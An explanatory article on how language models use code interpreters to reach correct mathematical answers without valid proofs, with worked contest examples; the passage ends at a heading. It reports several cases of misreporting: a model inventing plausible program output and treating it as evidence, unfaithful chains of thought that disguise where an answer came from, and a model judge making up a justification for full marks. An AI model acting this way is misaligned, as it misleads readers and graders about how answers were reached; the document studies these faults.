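# Code in place of proof: how language models reach correct mathematical answers without writing the reasoning

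## Answers, proofs and programs: the background

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer mathematics problems by writing text. Many can also write a short program, run it and read the output. This lets them reach correct answers with very little mathematics. The model searches through candidates or computes a value numerically, then reports a number that fits without proving that it is right. Researchers have begun to measure how this affects written solutions and what readers can still learn from them.

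A problem from the 1986 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for US high-school students, allows both approaches. Contestants had to find the largest positive integer n for which n³ + 100 is divisible by n + 10. Art of Problem Solving's *1986 AIME Problems/Problem 5*, a page on a wiki for competition mathematics, collects six short solutions, and all of them come down to the same fact. Because n³ + 1000 factors as (n + 10)(n² − 10n + 100), one can write

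n³ + 100 = (n + 10)(n² − 10n + 100) − 900.

The product on the right is a multiple of n + 10 for every n, so n + 10 divides the left side exactly when it divides 900. The largest divisor of 900 is 900 itself, so n + 10 is at most 900 and the answer is 890.

The other solution needs no algebra. A program of four or five lines tries every n from 1 to 999, keeps each one for which the division leaves no remainder, and prints the last one it kept, 890. This answer is correct, and the search confirms that 890 qualifies and that nothing from 891 to 999 does. But 890 is the largest only if no greater integer works, and the program checks no integer above 999. If the same loop stopped at 800, it would print 440, and the output would not show that a larger solution exists.

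AIME answers always lie between 0 and 999, so the loop has covered every possibility. This argument is enough to score the point, but its key premise is a fact about the exam rather than about divisibility.

### The vocabulary

Most comparisons of models on mathematics use *final-answer accuracy*, the share of problems on which the model's last stated answer matches the reference answer. Nothing the model wrote before that answer affects the score, so the factorisation and the loop score the same.

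Final-answer accuracy is popular partly because a simple program can check it by comparing two strings. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide to testing AI systems, lists speed, low cost and objectivity among the strengths of such checks. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) observe that developers' announcements and technical reports consistently present progress in "reasoning" as this kind of accuracy. They object that very different processes can produce the same answers, so the score is of little use for understanding why a model succeeded or failed on a particular problem.

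A *derivation* is a chain of stated steps from the problem's conditions to the answer. A *proof* is a derivation complete enough to show that the answer is correct and that no other answer is. A derivation can fall short of a proof by a single step. One of the six AIME solutions starts by assuming that n + 10 divides n³ + 100. Since n + 10 always divides n³ + 1000, it must also divide the difference, 900, so n cannot exceed 890. This does not show that 890 works, because the argument assumed the divisibility. Another of the six solutions ends with the missing check that 900 divides 890³ + 100.

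A *code interpreter* is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which the model runs the programs it writes and reads their output. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a documentation page for software developers, describes such a tool for the programming language Python and notes that a model whose code fails can keep rewriting and rerunning it until it succeeds. The page's first example instructs the model to act as a personal maths tutor and to answer questions by writing and running code. The model is then asked to solve 3x + 11 = 14, which most pupils could do in their heads. The example is only a demonstration of the interface, but it shows how a developer can make code the standard method for any mathematics question, including those that don't need it.

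The intermediate text that a model writes before its answer is its *chain of thought*. Models write it mainly because doing so improves their performance, as Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues point out in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). Once it is written, people and other models can read it. The *transcript* includes more. Anthropic's guide defines it as the complete record of an attempt, including reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results. For a mathematics problem, that means the text, the code, the program output and the final answer. Nwadike and colleagues count traces of tool use, like text and symbols, as observable forms of reasoning. On that view, the loop in the 1986 problem is a stated step that readers can inspect like any other, and its flaw is that it does not run far enough.

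Finally, a *model judge* is a language model that grades or compares other models' solutions. Researchers use judges because string matching cannot assess an argument and human experts are slow and expensive. Anthropic describes model-based graders as flexible on open-ended work, but cautions that they can give different verdicts from run to run and need calibration against human graders. A correct final answer can also sway them. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes two cases in which a judge passed a flawed solution because its final number was right. In one, the judge solved the problem itself, confirmed the answer and never examined the scrambled order of the student's steps. In the other, it noticed that the steps ran backwards but made up a justification for full marks. Two cases cannot show how often this happens, but the weakness matters for any study that uses judges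 to measure the quality of reasoning.

### Correct, valid and faithful

When a model gives an answer with some working, we can ask whether the answer is right, whether the stated steps justify it (*validity*), and whether those steps produced it (*faithfulness*). Nwadike and colleagues define the last two fairly exactly. A trace is valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. It is faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on to reach its answer.

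An answer can be correct, the reasoning given for it can be valid, and that reasoning can be how the answer was reached. Each of these can fail while the other two hold. Suppose four friends share a restaurant bill of £48. One of them misreads it as £84, divides by four and says they each owe £21. Her division is valid and is how she got her answer, but the answer is wrong because she started with the wrong figure.

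A pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both 6s, which leaves 1/4. The answer is right and the working is a true record of what he did, but the method is invalid. It would turn 36/64 into 3/4, when the correct value is 9/16.

A student who copies an answer from the back of the textbook and then writes a correct derivation of it has given an unfaithful account of how they got the answer, because the derivation did not produce it. A teacher would find no error in the derivation, but if the book had misprinted the answer, the student might well have altered the steps to fit.

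*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways in which a small model reached correct answers by unsound steps, and uses the cancelled sixes to illustrate one of them. In another, which resembles the loop, the model tests n = 1, 2 and 3, finds that n² + n is even each time, and concludes that it is even for every n. The conclusion is true because n² + n is the product of two neighbouring integers, one of which must be even, but three test cases do not prove it, and neither would 999. Mang and colleagues also found signs that a model can access a correct answer independently of its written reasoning, much like the student with the textbook.

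Correct answers with faulty reasoning are common enough to matter, even in recent models. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions that three leading models wrote to hard physics questions, and labelled the answer and the reasoning separately. They judged 130 solutions sound throughout and 83 wrong in their final answer. The other 24, about 16 per cent of the correct answers, had an error in the reasoning. The figure is rough, because the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of those 24 solutions. It also leaves out missing proofs, the fault that matters most when models use code, because they counted false statements as errors but not the absence of a proof. They would probably have labelled a solution as sound if it reported the result of the 1986 loop and claimed nothing false about its range.

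Teachers have reasons to look at the working, as do students who learn from a model's solutions. *MAMath-Bench* (2026), a set of test problems modelled on classroom mathematics, is based on the observation that intermediate errors can reveal a misunderstanding even when the final answer is correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes learners who follow the detailed steps to gain an intuitive grasp of a concept, which they cannot do when a loop outputs only 890.

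Validity is a property of the text, so a competent reader can in principle check it by reading. Faithfulness concerns the relation between the text and a process inside the model that nobody observes directly. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Later work has kept this distinction. It is easy to mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this situation.

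Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by altering a recorded step and seeing whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, and it treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

For the 1986 problem, a transcript that contains the loop, its output and the answer 890 is very likely faithful, because the number did come from the program. But the argument is not valid, since a search up to 999 does not show that 890 is the largest solution. Now suppose that the model runs the loop, sees 890, and then writes out the factorisation as if it had found the answer that way. The reader gets a proof but is misled about where the number came from. The solution with the weaker argument can therefore be the more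 faithful one, so a reader who wants both validity and faithfulness has to check each separately.

### Code beside a derivation, and code in its place

None of this is an objection to machine calculation. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) study a fault they call tool-induced myopia, in which a model's reasoning narrows to what the code tool can compute. They explicitly exempt models that use code only for precise computation, such as evaluating a determinant or finding a root numerically, and also supply the necessary derivations.

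The work on the 1986 problem can be divided this way. The model can argue that n + 10 must divide 900, so that n is at most 890, and then have a program confirm that 890³ + 100 equals 704,969,100, which is 900 times 783,299, since people often get such multiplications wrong. The argument is still needed to cover the infinitely many values of n, which no program could check one by one. This is good practice for a mathematician with a computer too.

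The dispute is about what happens when code replaces the derivation. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues are concerned about cases where the model enumerates when it should prove, or treats a check of some cases as a guarantee about all of them. The model may also stop as soon as the program returns a plausible number. Final-answer accuracy cannot distinguish these solutions from proper derivations, because both end in the same correct answer. A check of the individual steps may also miss the fault, because every sentence around a loop can be true even though the model left out a necessary step.

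People read a model's written reasoning to decide whether to trust its answer and to learn how the model works. *State over Tokens* (2025) warns that text that only resembles careful deliberation can raise their trust without justifying it. Such text can also give them a wrong idea of how the model reached the answer.

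## How a model hands calculation to code

In a transcript with code, the sandbox produces the programs' output and the model writes everything else. To see how the model reached its answer, a reader has to distinguish the two and note the order in which they appear.

### One problem from start to finish

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, print a solution that shows the process well. It comes from TRICE-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model they trained for *tool-integrated reasoning*, in which written reasoning alternates with running code. The problem is to count the different necklaces of 16 beads, each red or blue, with no three neighbouring beads of the same colour. Two colourings count as the same necklace if rotating or flipping one gives the other.

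The model begins in prose with Burnside's lemma, a standard theorem for counting things up to symmetry. By the lemma, the number of necklaces N is the average number of permitted colourings that a symmetry leaves unchanged:

N = (1/32) Σ |Fix(g)|

The sum runs over the necklace's 32 symmetries g, which are 16 rotations (including the one that moves nothing) and 16 reflections. |Fix(g)| is the number of permitted colourings that g leaves unchanged.

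To use the formula, the model needs those numbers. A rotation by k places leaves a colouring unchanged exactly when the colours repeat every d beads, where d is the greatest common divisor of k and 16. So the model writes a short Python program that counts the permitted repeating patterns of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 by trying them all. The surrounding software runs the program and pastes its output into the model's context, the text the model reads before it generates the next word. The counts are 0, 2, 6, 46 and 2206.

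The model continues in prose from these five numbers. One rotation corresponds to length 16, one to length 8, two to length 4, four to length 2 and eight to length 1, so the rotations contribute 2206 + 46 + 12 + 8 + 0 = 2272. A second program handles the reflections. Eight have an axis through two opposite beads and leave 42 colourings unchanged each, and the other eight have an axis between beads and leave 26 each, which adds 544. The answer is (2272 + 544)/32 = 88, which matches the reference answer. Before stating it, the model also has the sandbox list all 2206 permitted colourings and group those that rotations and flips turn into one another, which gives 88 groups.

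Cheng and colleagues write the loop as a change of state. At turn τ the state is (x, H_τ, E_τ), where x is the problem, H_τ is the history of everything written so far and E_τ is the condition of the sandbox, including any stored variables. The model then takes an action a_τ. If the action is prose, it simply joins the history. If it is a program, the sandbox runs it and returns an observation o_τ, such as printed output or an error message, and the next state is

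s_τ+1 = (x, H_τ ⊕ a_τ ⊕ o_τ, E_τ+1),

where ⊕ means "append". The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or runs out of turns. Failed programs and their error messages stay in the history, and the model reads them along with everything else.

The sandbox keeps variables in memory between programs, so the program that sorts the colourings can reuse the list that the previous program left behind. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this arrangement, which resembles a Jupyter notebook, with older ones that ran every block of code in isolation. Keeping variables saves repetition, but someone checking a late program may have to read several earlier ones to find out what its variables contain.

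The software also has to detect when the model has finished a program. It can wait for a special marker after the code, but if the model leaves the marker out, the program may never run. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) therefore have the software look for a complete block of code and run it as soon as it finds one.

### Which words the model learns to write

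Developers usually build the split between model and sandbox into training. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, give the formula for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions. Training tries to make this quantity small:

L = −(1/Σδ_j) Σ δ_j log P(X_j | X_1, …, X_j−1)

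P is the probability the model assigns to the j-th token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. The switch δ_j is 1 for tokens of prose or code and 0 for program output. The model therefore learns to write programs and continue from their results, but is not trained to produce the results itself. Bai et al. and Li et al. also exclude program output from the calculation in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. Li et al. found that this made training much less likely to collapse.

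A model can still make up the output of its code. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned one version of a model only on solutions with code, then ran it without a sandbox to execute its code. On one problem it wrote a Python routine, invented a plausible result and used that result as evidence for its next step. It did the same for several more cases, then got stuck in a loop until it reached its token limit. Invented output can look just like real output, so a reader needs a record of which lines the sandbox returned.

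Even real output from a program that ran without error doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Bai and colleagues examined 960 solutions to 60 AIME problems, and 345 of the solutions were correct. At least one program failed to run in 39.4 per cent of the correct solutions, while every program ran without error in 36.0 per cent of the wrong ones. Bai and colleagues blame all of that 36 per cent on flawed code that still runs, but the count doesn't establish this, because the mistake could also be in the prose. They suggest, plausibly, that such code does harm because the model has to revise after an error message but may stop when it gets a clean result.

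### A late check that hid the mistake

The necklace problem went wrong for Qwen3-30B-Thinking-2507, the model from which Cheng and colleagues trained TRICE-30B. It chose Burnside's lemma as well, but did all the counting in prose. Its total came to 2420, and 2420/32 = 75.625. Since nobody can make five-eighths of a necklace, at least one of the counts had to be wrong. (The correct total is 2816.)

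The model then used the interpreter for the first and only time. Its program reused assumptions from the prose instead of counting any colourings afresh. One of these was a single figure for all 16 reflections, although the two kinds of reflection leave different numbers of colourings unchanged. The program also used integer division, which discards the remainder. The sandbox returned 75, which the model gave as its answer.

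The rounding removed the one clear sign of trouble. The program ran without an error, and a reader who skipped to the end would find a whole number that a computer seemed to confirm. But the program could hardly expose a mistake it had copied from the prose. TRICE-30B's final check is stronger evidence because it sorts the colourings into groups without using Burnside's lemma or the separate counts for reflections.

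Cheng and colleagues chose this single pair of solutions to illustrate the benefit of their training, so it cannot show how often late code hides an error. Li and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, also tended to work through a calculation in prose before turning to code. They also noticed it laboriously recalculating Python's results by hand. To correct these habits, they inserted hints into the training examples, some of which told the model not to doubt Python's arithmetic. They kept the model's checks on the logic of the code, which are needed because Python can correctly carry out a mistaken instruction, as it did with the division in the necklace problem.

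### From a single program to optional calls

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues trace the idea of handing calculation to a machine to two papers from 2022, *Program-Aided Language Models* by Gao and colleagues and *Program of Thoughts* by Chen and colleagues. In both, the model wrote its solution as a program and a computer ran it to get the answer. This addressed a common weakness of language models, which could often set up a calculation correctly but then make arithmetic mistakes. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues report that earlier work gained up to 13.5 per cent on grade-school mathematics.

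A model that writes a single program has to plan the whole solution before it sees any results. ToRA, which Gou and colleagues introduced in 2023, alternated between prose and code, so the model could read one result before choosing the next step. Li and colleagues credit ToRA with pioneering this approach for mathematics.

Later developers let the model choose when to call a tool. OpenAI (2025) writes in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that the models use tools, including Python, within their chains of thought. The company trained the models to reason about when and how to use them, according to the launch announcement quoted in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (Willison, 2025).

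Cheng and colleagues offered a Python tool to Qwen3's thinking models, which write long reasoning before they answer, and the models almost never used it in 400 attempts. Bai and colleagues told their model that it could write code "if needed", and by the end of training nearly every response contained some. So whether a transcript contains code may depend more on how developers trained the model than on what the problem required.

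### Four purposes of code

Cheng and colleagues distinguish four things a program can do for a solution, which differ in how much of the mathematical argument is left to the prose.

In *empirical discovery*, code computes small cases to reveal a pattern. One problem calls a positive integer k "good" if there are positive integers a < b with a³ = (ka + 1)b + k, and asks for the sum of all good k up to 1997. TRICE-30B's program tried values of a up to 2000 and found 16 good numbers, namely every integer from 2 to 12, and then 27, 30, 64, 112 and 418. These add up to 728, which is nowhere near the answer. The gaps come from the limit on a. If a = k³ and b = k⁵ − k, then

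(ka + 1)b + k = (k⁴ + 1)(k⁵ − k) + k = k⁹ = a³,

so every k from 2 upwards is good. The unbroken run stops at 12 because 12³ is 1728 and 13³ is 2197, which is past the limit. Since k = 1 fails, the correct sum is 1,995,002. The output was useful because it contained regular families, which the model went on to generalise, but it would have been a terrible substitute for the algebra.

*Algorithmic search* means working through a large space of possible solutions. In the paper's example, 60 real numbers in a circle add up to zero, neighbours differ by at most 1, and the task is to find the largest possible sum of every twelfth number. The model passed the conditions to an optimisation program, which returned 15.0. A short proof gives the same answer. A number d places from a selected one is at least the selected number minus d. If each of the five selected numbers has its own block of 12 places,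 these lower bounds add up to 12S − 180, where S is the sum of the selected numbers. The total of all 60 numbers is zero, so S is at most 15, and numbers that fall steadily from 3 to −3 and rise again achieve it.

In *computation offloading*, the model works out what to compute, then uses code as a calculator for the arithmetic or algebra. Bai and colleagues give an example in which a model has to find the largest real part of an expression in a complex number z with |z| = 4. The model reduces the problem in prose to maximising 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ, uses the fact that the maximum is √(324² + 432²), and runs Python to confirm that this is 540.

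In *conjecture verification*, code tests a result that the model has already reached in prose. Both necklace solutions include such a check, but Qwen's program repeated the assumptions it should have tested, which made it much less useful than TRICE-30B's, which sorted every permitted colouring.

Of these purposes, algorithmic search comes closest to replacing an argument. A program that checks every possibility leaves nothing for a proof to rule out, although someone still has to show that its list of possibilities is complete. Offloading replaces only a calculation, and the prose still has to make the argument that uses it. Discovery only suggests what to prove. A verification is as strong as its method, and TRICE-30B's last check was strong because it was actually an exhaustive search.

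Cheng and colleagues had another model, Gemini-3-Flash, label each problem that TRICE-30B solved with the main purpose of the code. Exploring and searching were more common than precise arithmetic. This is only a rough guide, since each solution gets one label even if it contains many programs, and the count leaves out failures. But it does show that the model often used code to help find the answer, which is where a missing argument is most likely to matter.

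Li and colleagues sorted uses of code into calculation, which produces something new, and verification, which checks something already in the text. The balance between the two depends on the model. Verification made up 68.2 or 82.4 per cent of uses (the paper gives both figures) in a model they trained with one general hint to use Python, and about half in the model they trained with targeted hints.

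### What code adds to accuracy

Code considerably raises the final-answer accuracy of models with the right training. Cheng and colleagues tested TRICE-30B and the smaller TRICE-4B with and without the interpreter, using eight attempts at each question. The problem sets include the 2025 AIME, the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), BeyondAIME (a harder collection from ByteDance), IMOAnswerBench (olympiad problems with short answers) and APEX 2025 (contest problems that most open models fail).

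| Problem set (accuracy in per cent) | 4B, text only | 4B, with code | 30B, text only | 30B, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 79.2 | 96.7 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 71.3 | 86.7 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 58.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 61.0 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 80.3 |
| APEX 2025 | 5.6 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

On AIME 2025, the larger model went from 26 wrong answers in 240 attempts to 2. Cheng and colleagues report that the problems solved only with code mostly involved algorithmic search. These are hard to solve in prose, because writing out thousands of iterations takes a lot of space and one slip can spoil the result. Some of the gain therefore comes from work that can produce a correct number without a derivation.

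Simply attaching an interpreter may not help. Qwen3-30B-Thinking dropped from 66.0 to 58.0 per cent on BeyondAIME when Cheng and colleagues offered it the tool. The model hardly wrote any programs, so bad code cannot explain the drop. Cheng and colleagues think offering the tool disrupted the model's reasoning.

When OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, it reported in *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* that the model scored 99.5 per cent on AIME 2025 with a Python interpreter. It also warned against comparing this score with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier. A loop over the permitted answers, for example, was enough to solve the 1986 problem. Li and colleagues nevertheless list o4-mini's score in the same column as the 79.2 per cent that OpenAI's earlier o1 model achieved without tools, with a tick in another column to mark the difference.

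Top AIME scores are now so high that the exam can show little further benefit from code. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 100 per cent on the 2026 exam and at 81.25 per cent on APEX 2025, far above either TRICE model. Gains from code in small open models may not carry over to systems that already solve most of these problems.

How much code helps also depends on the branch of mathematics. Bai and colleagues compared text-only and code-assisted solutions to problems from AIME 2024 and the olympiad-level set OlymMATH. Code helped substantially in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but only marginally in geometry, and reinforcement learning did not close the gap. They suggest that geometry problems depend more on setting up the figure correctly than on exact computation. If the model misunderstands the figure, its program will compute the wrong quantity,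 even if the arithmetic is exact. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model, and stronger models might translate figures into coordinates more reliably.

Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems meant to be solved with code. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 20 recent Project Euler problems, giving them Python and C++ interpreters and up to 20 executions per problem. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest, at 55 per cent (±11 points), and Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest, at 12.5 per cent. GPT-5 averaged 91.3 per cent on four conventional contests with numerical answers.

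These scores are for 2025 models, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the MathArena platform has kept adding models and problem sets. The scores still show that an interpreter does not make every computational problem easy. On Project Euler, the obvious search often takes far too long, so the solver first has to find mathematics that shortens it. The site requires only the right number, so a contestant does not have to write a proof.

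## When a computation proves an answer and when it only suggests one

A program can check only finitely many cases, while a mathematics problem often asks about infinitely many. In the 1986 AIME problem, algebra shows that n is at most 890, so checking finitely many cases is enough, but the loop is the same with or without that algebra. Whether a computation proves an answer therefore tends to depend on a statement outside the program, and the statement needed depends on what the program did.

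| What the program did | What the output establishes | What a proof still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tried every member of a finite set | The answer for that set | An argument that the set contains every possibility |
| Tried all values up to a bound | The solutions below the bound | A reason why none lies above it |
| Found an object that meets the conditions | That such an object exists | An argument that no other, or no better, object exists |
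| Computed small cases that follow a pattern | The pattern in those cases | A derivation that covers every case |
| Computed a number that matches a formula | Agreement to a certain number of digits | A derivation of the formula, or an error bound that rules out every other candidate |

### Six consecutive integers

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues give several examples of tool-induced myopia, including a solution by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to a competition problem. The problem is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third.

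Call the numbers n, n + 1, …, n + 5. The model began in prose by supposing that the two largest numbers formed the third pair. That leaves three ways to pair the other four:

n(n + 1) + (n + 2)(n + 3) = (n + 4)(n + 5), so n² − 3n − 14 = 0

n(n + 2) + (n + 1)(n + 3) = (n + 4)(n + 5), so n² − 3n − 17 = 0

n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = (n + 4)(n + 5), so n² − 3n − 18 = 0

Only the last equation has a positive whole-number solution, n = 6, which gives 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11.

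The third pair does not have to contain the two largest numbers, so the model wrote a Python script to try all 15 ways of splitting the six numbers into pairs, for each n up to some bound. The script found n = 6 again and two more solutions, n = 1 (1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 5) and n = 2 (2 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 7). The model wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions" and gave the three sets as its answer, which is correct.

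The solution lacks a reason why no larger n works. Any two of the pairs use four different numbers. The sum of their products is smallest when those four are n to n + 3, paired as n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), which equals 2n² + 6n + 2. No single product can exceed (n + 4)(n + 5), or n² + 9n + 20. So if two products add up to the third, then

2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20.

This rearranges to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, so n is at most 6. That leaves six values of n to check, with 15 splits each. The script found the solution at n = 6, so its search reached the bound. Together with the bound, those 90 cases complete the proof.

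The model had almost written this argument before it ran any code. Its third equation sets the smallest possible sum equal to the largest possible product, and n² − 3n − 18 is the same expression as in the bound. To complete the argument, the model only had to replace the equals sign with "at most".

A different program could have avoided the bound by looping over the finitely many ways of pairing the numbers, rather than over n, which can be any positive integer. For each pairing, and each choice of the pair whose product is the total, the condition is a quadratic equation in n. This gives 45 equations, each with at most two solutions, and a program can solve them exactly.

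### The lame king

In another example, the missing argument concerns the best possible result. A "lame king" is a chess piece that moves like a king but must change column on every move. It starts in the top-left cell of a 7 × 7 board, and the task is to find the greatest number of cells it can visit without visiting any twice.

OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered 43. To justify this, it needed a path through 43 cells and a proof that no path is longer, but its solution contains neither. It used the fact that every move changes the column by one to count how often the king must cross between columns. From this it derived that a tour of the whole board takes at least 7 moves, which doesn't limit how long a path can be. It then wrote that a "sharper" count gives a maximum of 42 moves, but didn't do the count. It also wrote that the path could be found by computer search or by hand, and listed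 some coordinates but left out most of the route.

The observation about columns was enough to prove the upper limit. Every move changes the column by one, so the king alternates between odd-numbered and even-numbered columns. The even columns, 2, 4 and 6, contain 21 cells. Since the king starts in column 1, it visits at most one more cell in the odd columns than in the even ones. It therefore visits at most 22 cells in the odd columns, and the total is at most 21 + 22 = 43.

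A zigzag reaches this limit. The king starts at the top of column 1, steps right to column 2, then moves diagonally down to the next cell of column 1, and alternates these moves until it has visited all 14 cells of the two columns. It steps from the bottom of column 2 to the bottom of column 3 and zigzags up columns 3 and 4. It then crosses to column 5 and zigzags down columns 5 and 6. That makes 42 cells, and a last step into the bottom-right corner makes 43.

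A computer search would help much more with finding the path than with proving the upper limit. Once a program prints a path, anyone can check its 42 moves, however the program found it. But a search that finds no path of 44 cells doesn't prove that none exists unless it covered every path. The king has six possible moves from a cell in the middle of the board, so a simple search would have far too many paths to try.

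Models also make this mistake without code, by assuming that the best arrangement is symmetric. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that did so on a hard optimisation problem and answered 3081, when the correct answer was 2625. In a simpler case, suppose a and b are non-negative numbers that add up to 2, and we want to maximise a² + b². The symmetric choice, a = b = 1, gives 2, which is the smallest possible value. The largest is 4, when one number is 2 and the other is 0.

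Numerical optimisers carry a similar risk. *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026), which presents a toolkit for exact calculation that language models can operate, gives an example from Medicare, the US health insurance programme. Medicare's star ratings sort quality scores into bins, with cut points that should minimise the variation within the bins. The usual clustering programs can stop at cut points that are better than similar placements but not the best overall. For scores along a line, a method from 1958 in effect considers every placement and returns the true minimum. Both methods output a list of cut points, and the lists may be identical, so a reader has to know which method was used to tell whether the result is guaranteed to be the minimum.

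### Patterns from small cases

Claude Opus 4 used code to look for a pattern in a problem about polynomials. In the problem, a set of k ≥ 2 points is *overdetermined* if a nonzero polynomial of degree at most k − 2 passes through all of them. The task is to find the greatest number of overdetermined subsets that a set of n points can have if it is not itself overdetermined. The answer is 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n.

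The model's programs found sets that achieved this number for n = 2, 3 and 4, and the model treated the agreement as confirmation. But (n − 2)² gives the same three values, 0, 1 and 4, and differs at n = 5, where it gives 9 instead of 11. The programs had also shown only that these numbers were achievable, and a different set of points might have done better.

One of the model's examples does not satisfy the definition. The model counted the points (0, 0) and (2, 0) as overdetermined because a constant polynomial passes through both, but that constant is zero and the problem requires a nonzero polynomial. Moving both points up by one fixes the example, so the final answer does not change. However, a program that used the model's interpretation would have counted such sets without any error message.

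A general proof compares a set with its subsets that have one point fewer. If two of these subsets were overdetermined, their polynomials would agree at so many shared points that they would have to be the same polynomial, and the whole set would be overdetermined. So a set that is not overdetermined has at most one overdetermined subset of that size. Applying this repeatedly, from n points down to two, and counting the subsets at each size gives the upper limit of 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n for every n.

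Patterns can hold for longer than three cases and still fail. Put n points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line, and count the regions inside, with the points placed so that no three lines cross at one spot. For one to five points, the counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Six points give 31. The doubling stops because the number of regions is really

1 + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24.

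The circle starts as one region. Each line adds one more, and so does each crossing. There is one line for every pair of points and one crossing for every four points, which gives the two fractions.

The first five counts would still be enough to prove the formula if the solver already knew that the answer was a polynomial in n of degree at most 4. Only one such polynomial fits five given values, and this one gives 31 at n = 6. The same data can therefore support a wrong guess or complete a proof, depending on what else the solver has established.

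A conjecture can hold for hundreds of millions of cases and still be false. Pólya's conjecture, from 1919, states that for every N from 2 upwards, at least half of the integers from 1 to N have an odd number of prime factors, counted with repetition (so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). Brian Haselgrove proved it false in 1958. It first fails at N = 906,150,257, so a program that tested the first 900 million values would find no exceptions.

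Case-by-case testing has been even less useful for the Mertens conjecture, a related claim about prime factors. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985, despite much numerical evidence in its favour, without producing a specific number at which it fails.

### Numbers that match a formula

A program can also return a decimal such as 1.644934, which a model recognises as π²/6. Mathematicians have algorithms for this kind of recognition. Given numbers x₁, …, xₙ to a certain precision, the algorithms PSLQ and LLL look for whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ, not all zero, such that

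a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ = 0

to that precision. If x₁ is the computed decimal and x₂ is π², they find 6x₁ − x₂ = 0.

With large enough coefficients, some relation will fit any list of decimals. Schwartz therefore accepts a relation only if its coefficients are far smaller than the largest the digits could resolve, it reappears at a second precision, and the program also recovers a known relation planted as a test. He used these methods to find formulas for integrals from particle physics, then checked that each formula agreed to at least thirty digits with a separate calculation at points not used to find it. Fifteen of his thirty formulas were for integrals others had already solved, and all fifteen matched the published results.

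Even so, Schwartz describes the evidence as numerical and does not claim symbolic proofs. He puts the probability that two independently computed numbers agree to thirty digits by coincidence at about 10⁻³⁰. That estimate accounts for chance, but two numbers can also be very close for a mathematical reason without being equal. For reasons in number theory, e^(π√163) differs from the integer 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than one part in 10²⁹. Such a near miss is less likely to pass Schwartz's test when a formula has to match at several points. A model that identifies a single number from a dozen digits has much weaker evidence.

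The digits themselves can also be wrong. Muller's recurrence, a standard example in numerical analysis, starts from x₀ = 2 and x₁ = −4 and continues with

xₙ₊₁ = 111 − 1130/xₙ + 3000/(xₙxₙ₋₁).

The sequence approaches 6, and x₁₀₀ is about 6.0000000161. Ordinary computer arithmetic, with about 16 digits, gives x₁₀₀ = 100, and so does arithmetic with 50 digits. Every rounding error introduces a small amount of a second solution of the recurrence, which grows about seventeen-fold per step relative to the true one. Rerunning a model's program at 50 digits as a check would therefore give the same wrong answer.

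*Ball arithmetic* guards against this by storing each number as a midpoint and a radius, and widening the radius as errors accumulate so that the true value always lies within that distance of the midpoint. In Muller's recurrence, the radius becomes infinite at 16 or 50 digits of working precision, which shows that none of the printed digits can be trusted. At 300 digits, ball arithmetic certifies the correct value.

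Such a calculation can prove that two numbers differ when their balls do not overlap, but it cannot prove that they are equal, since overlapping balls are also compatible with a tiny difference. But if a separate argument shows that the answer must be an integer, a calculation that gives a ball less than 1 wide proves the answer, because the ball can contain only one integer.

### Proofs that depend on a computer

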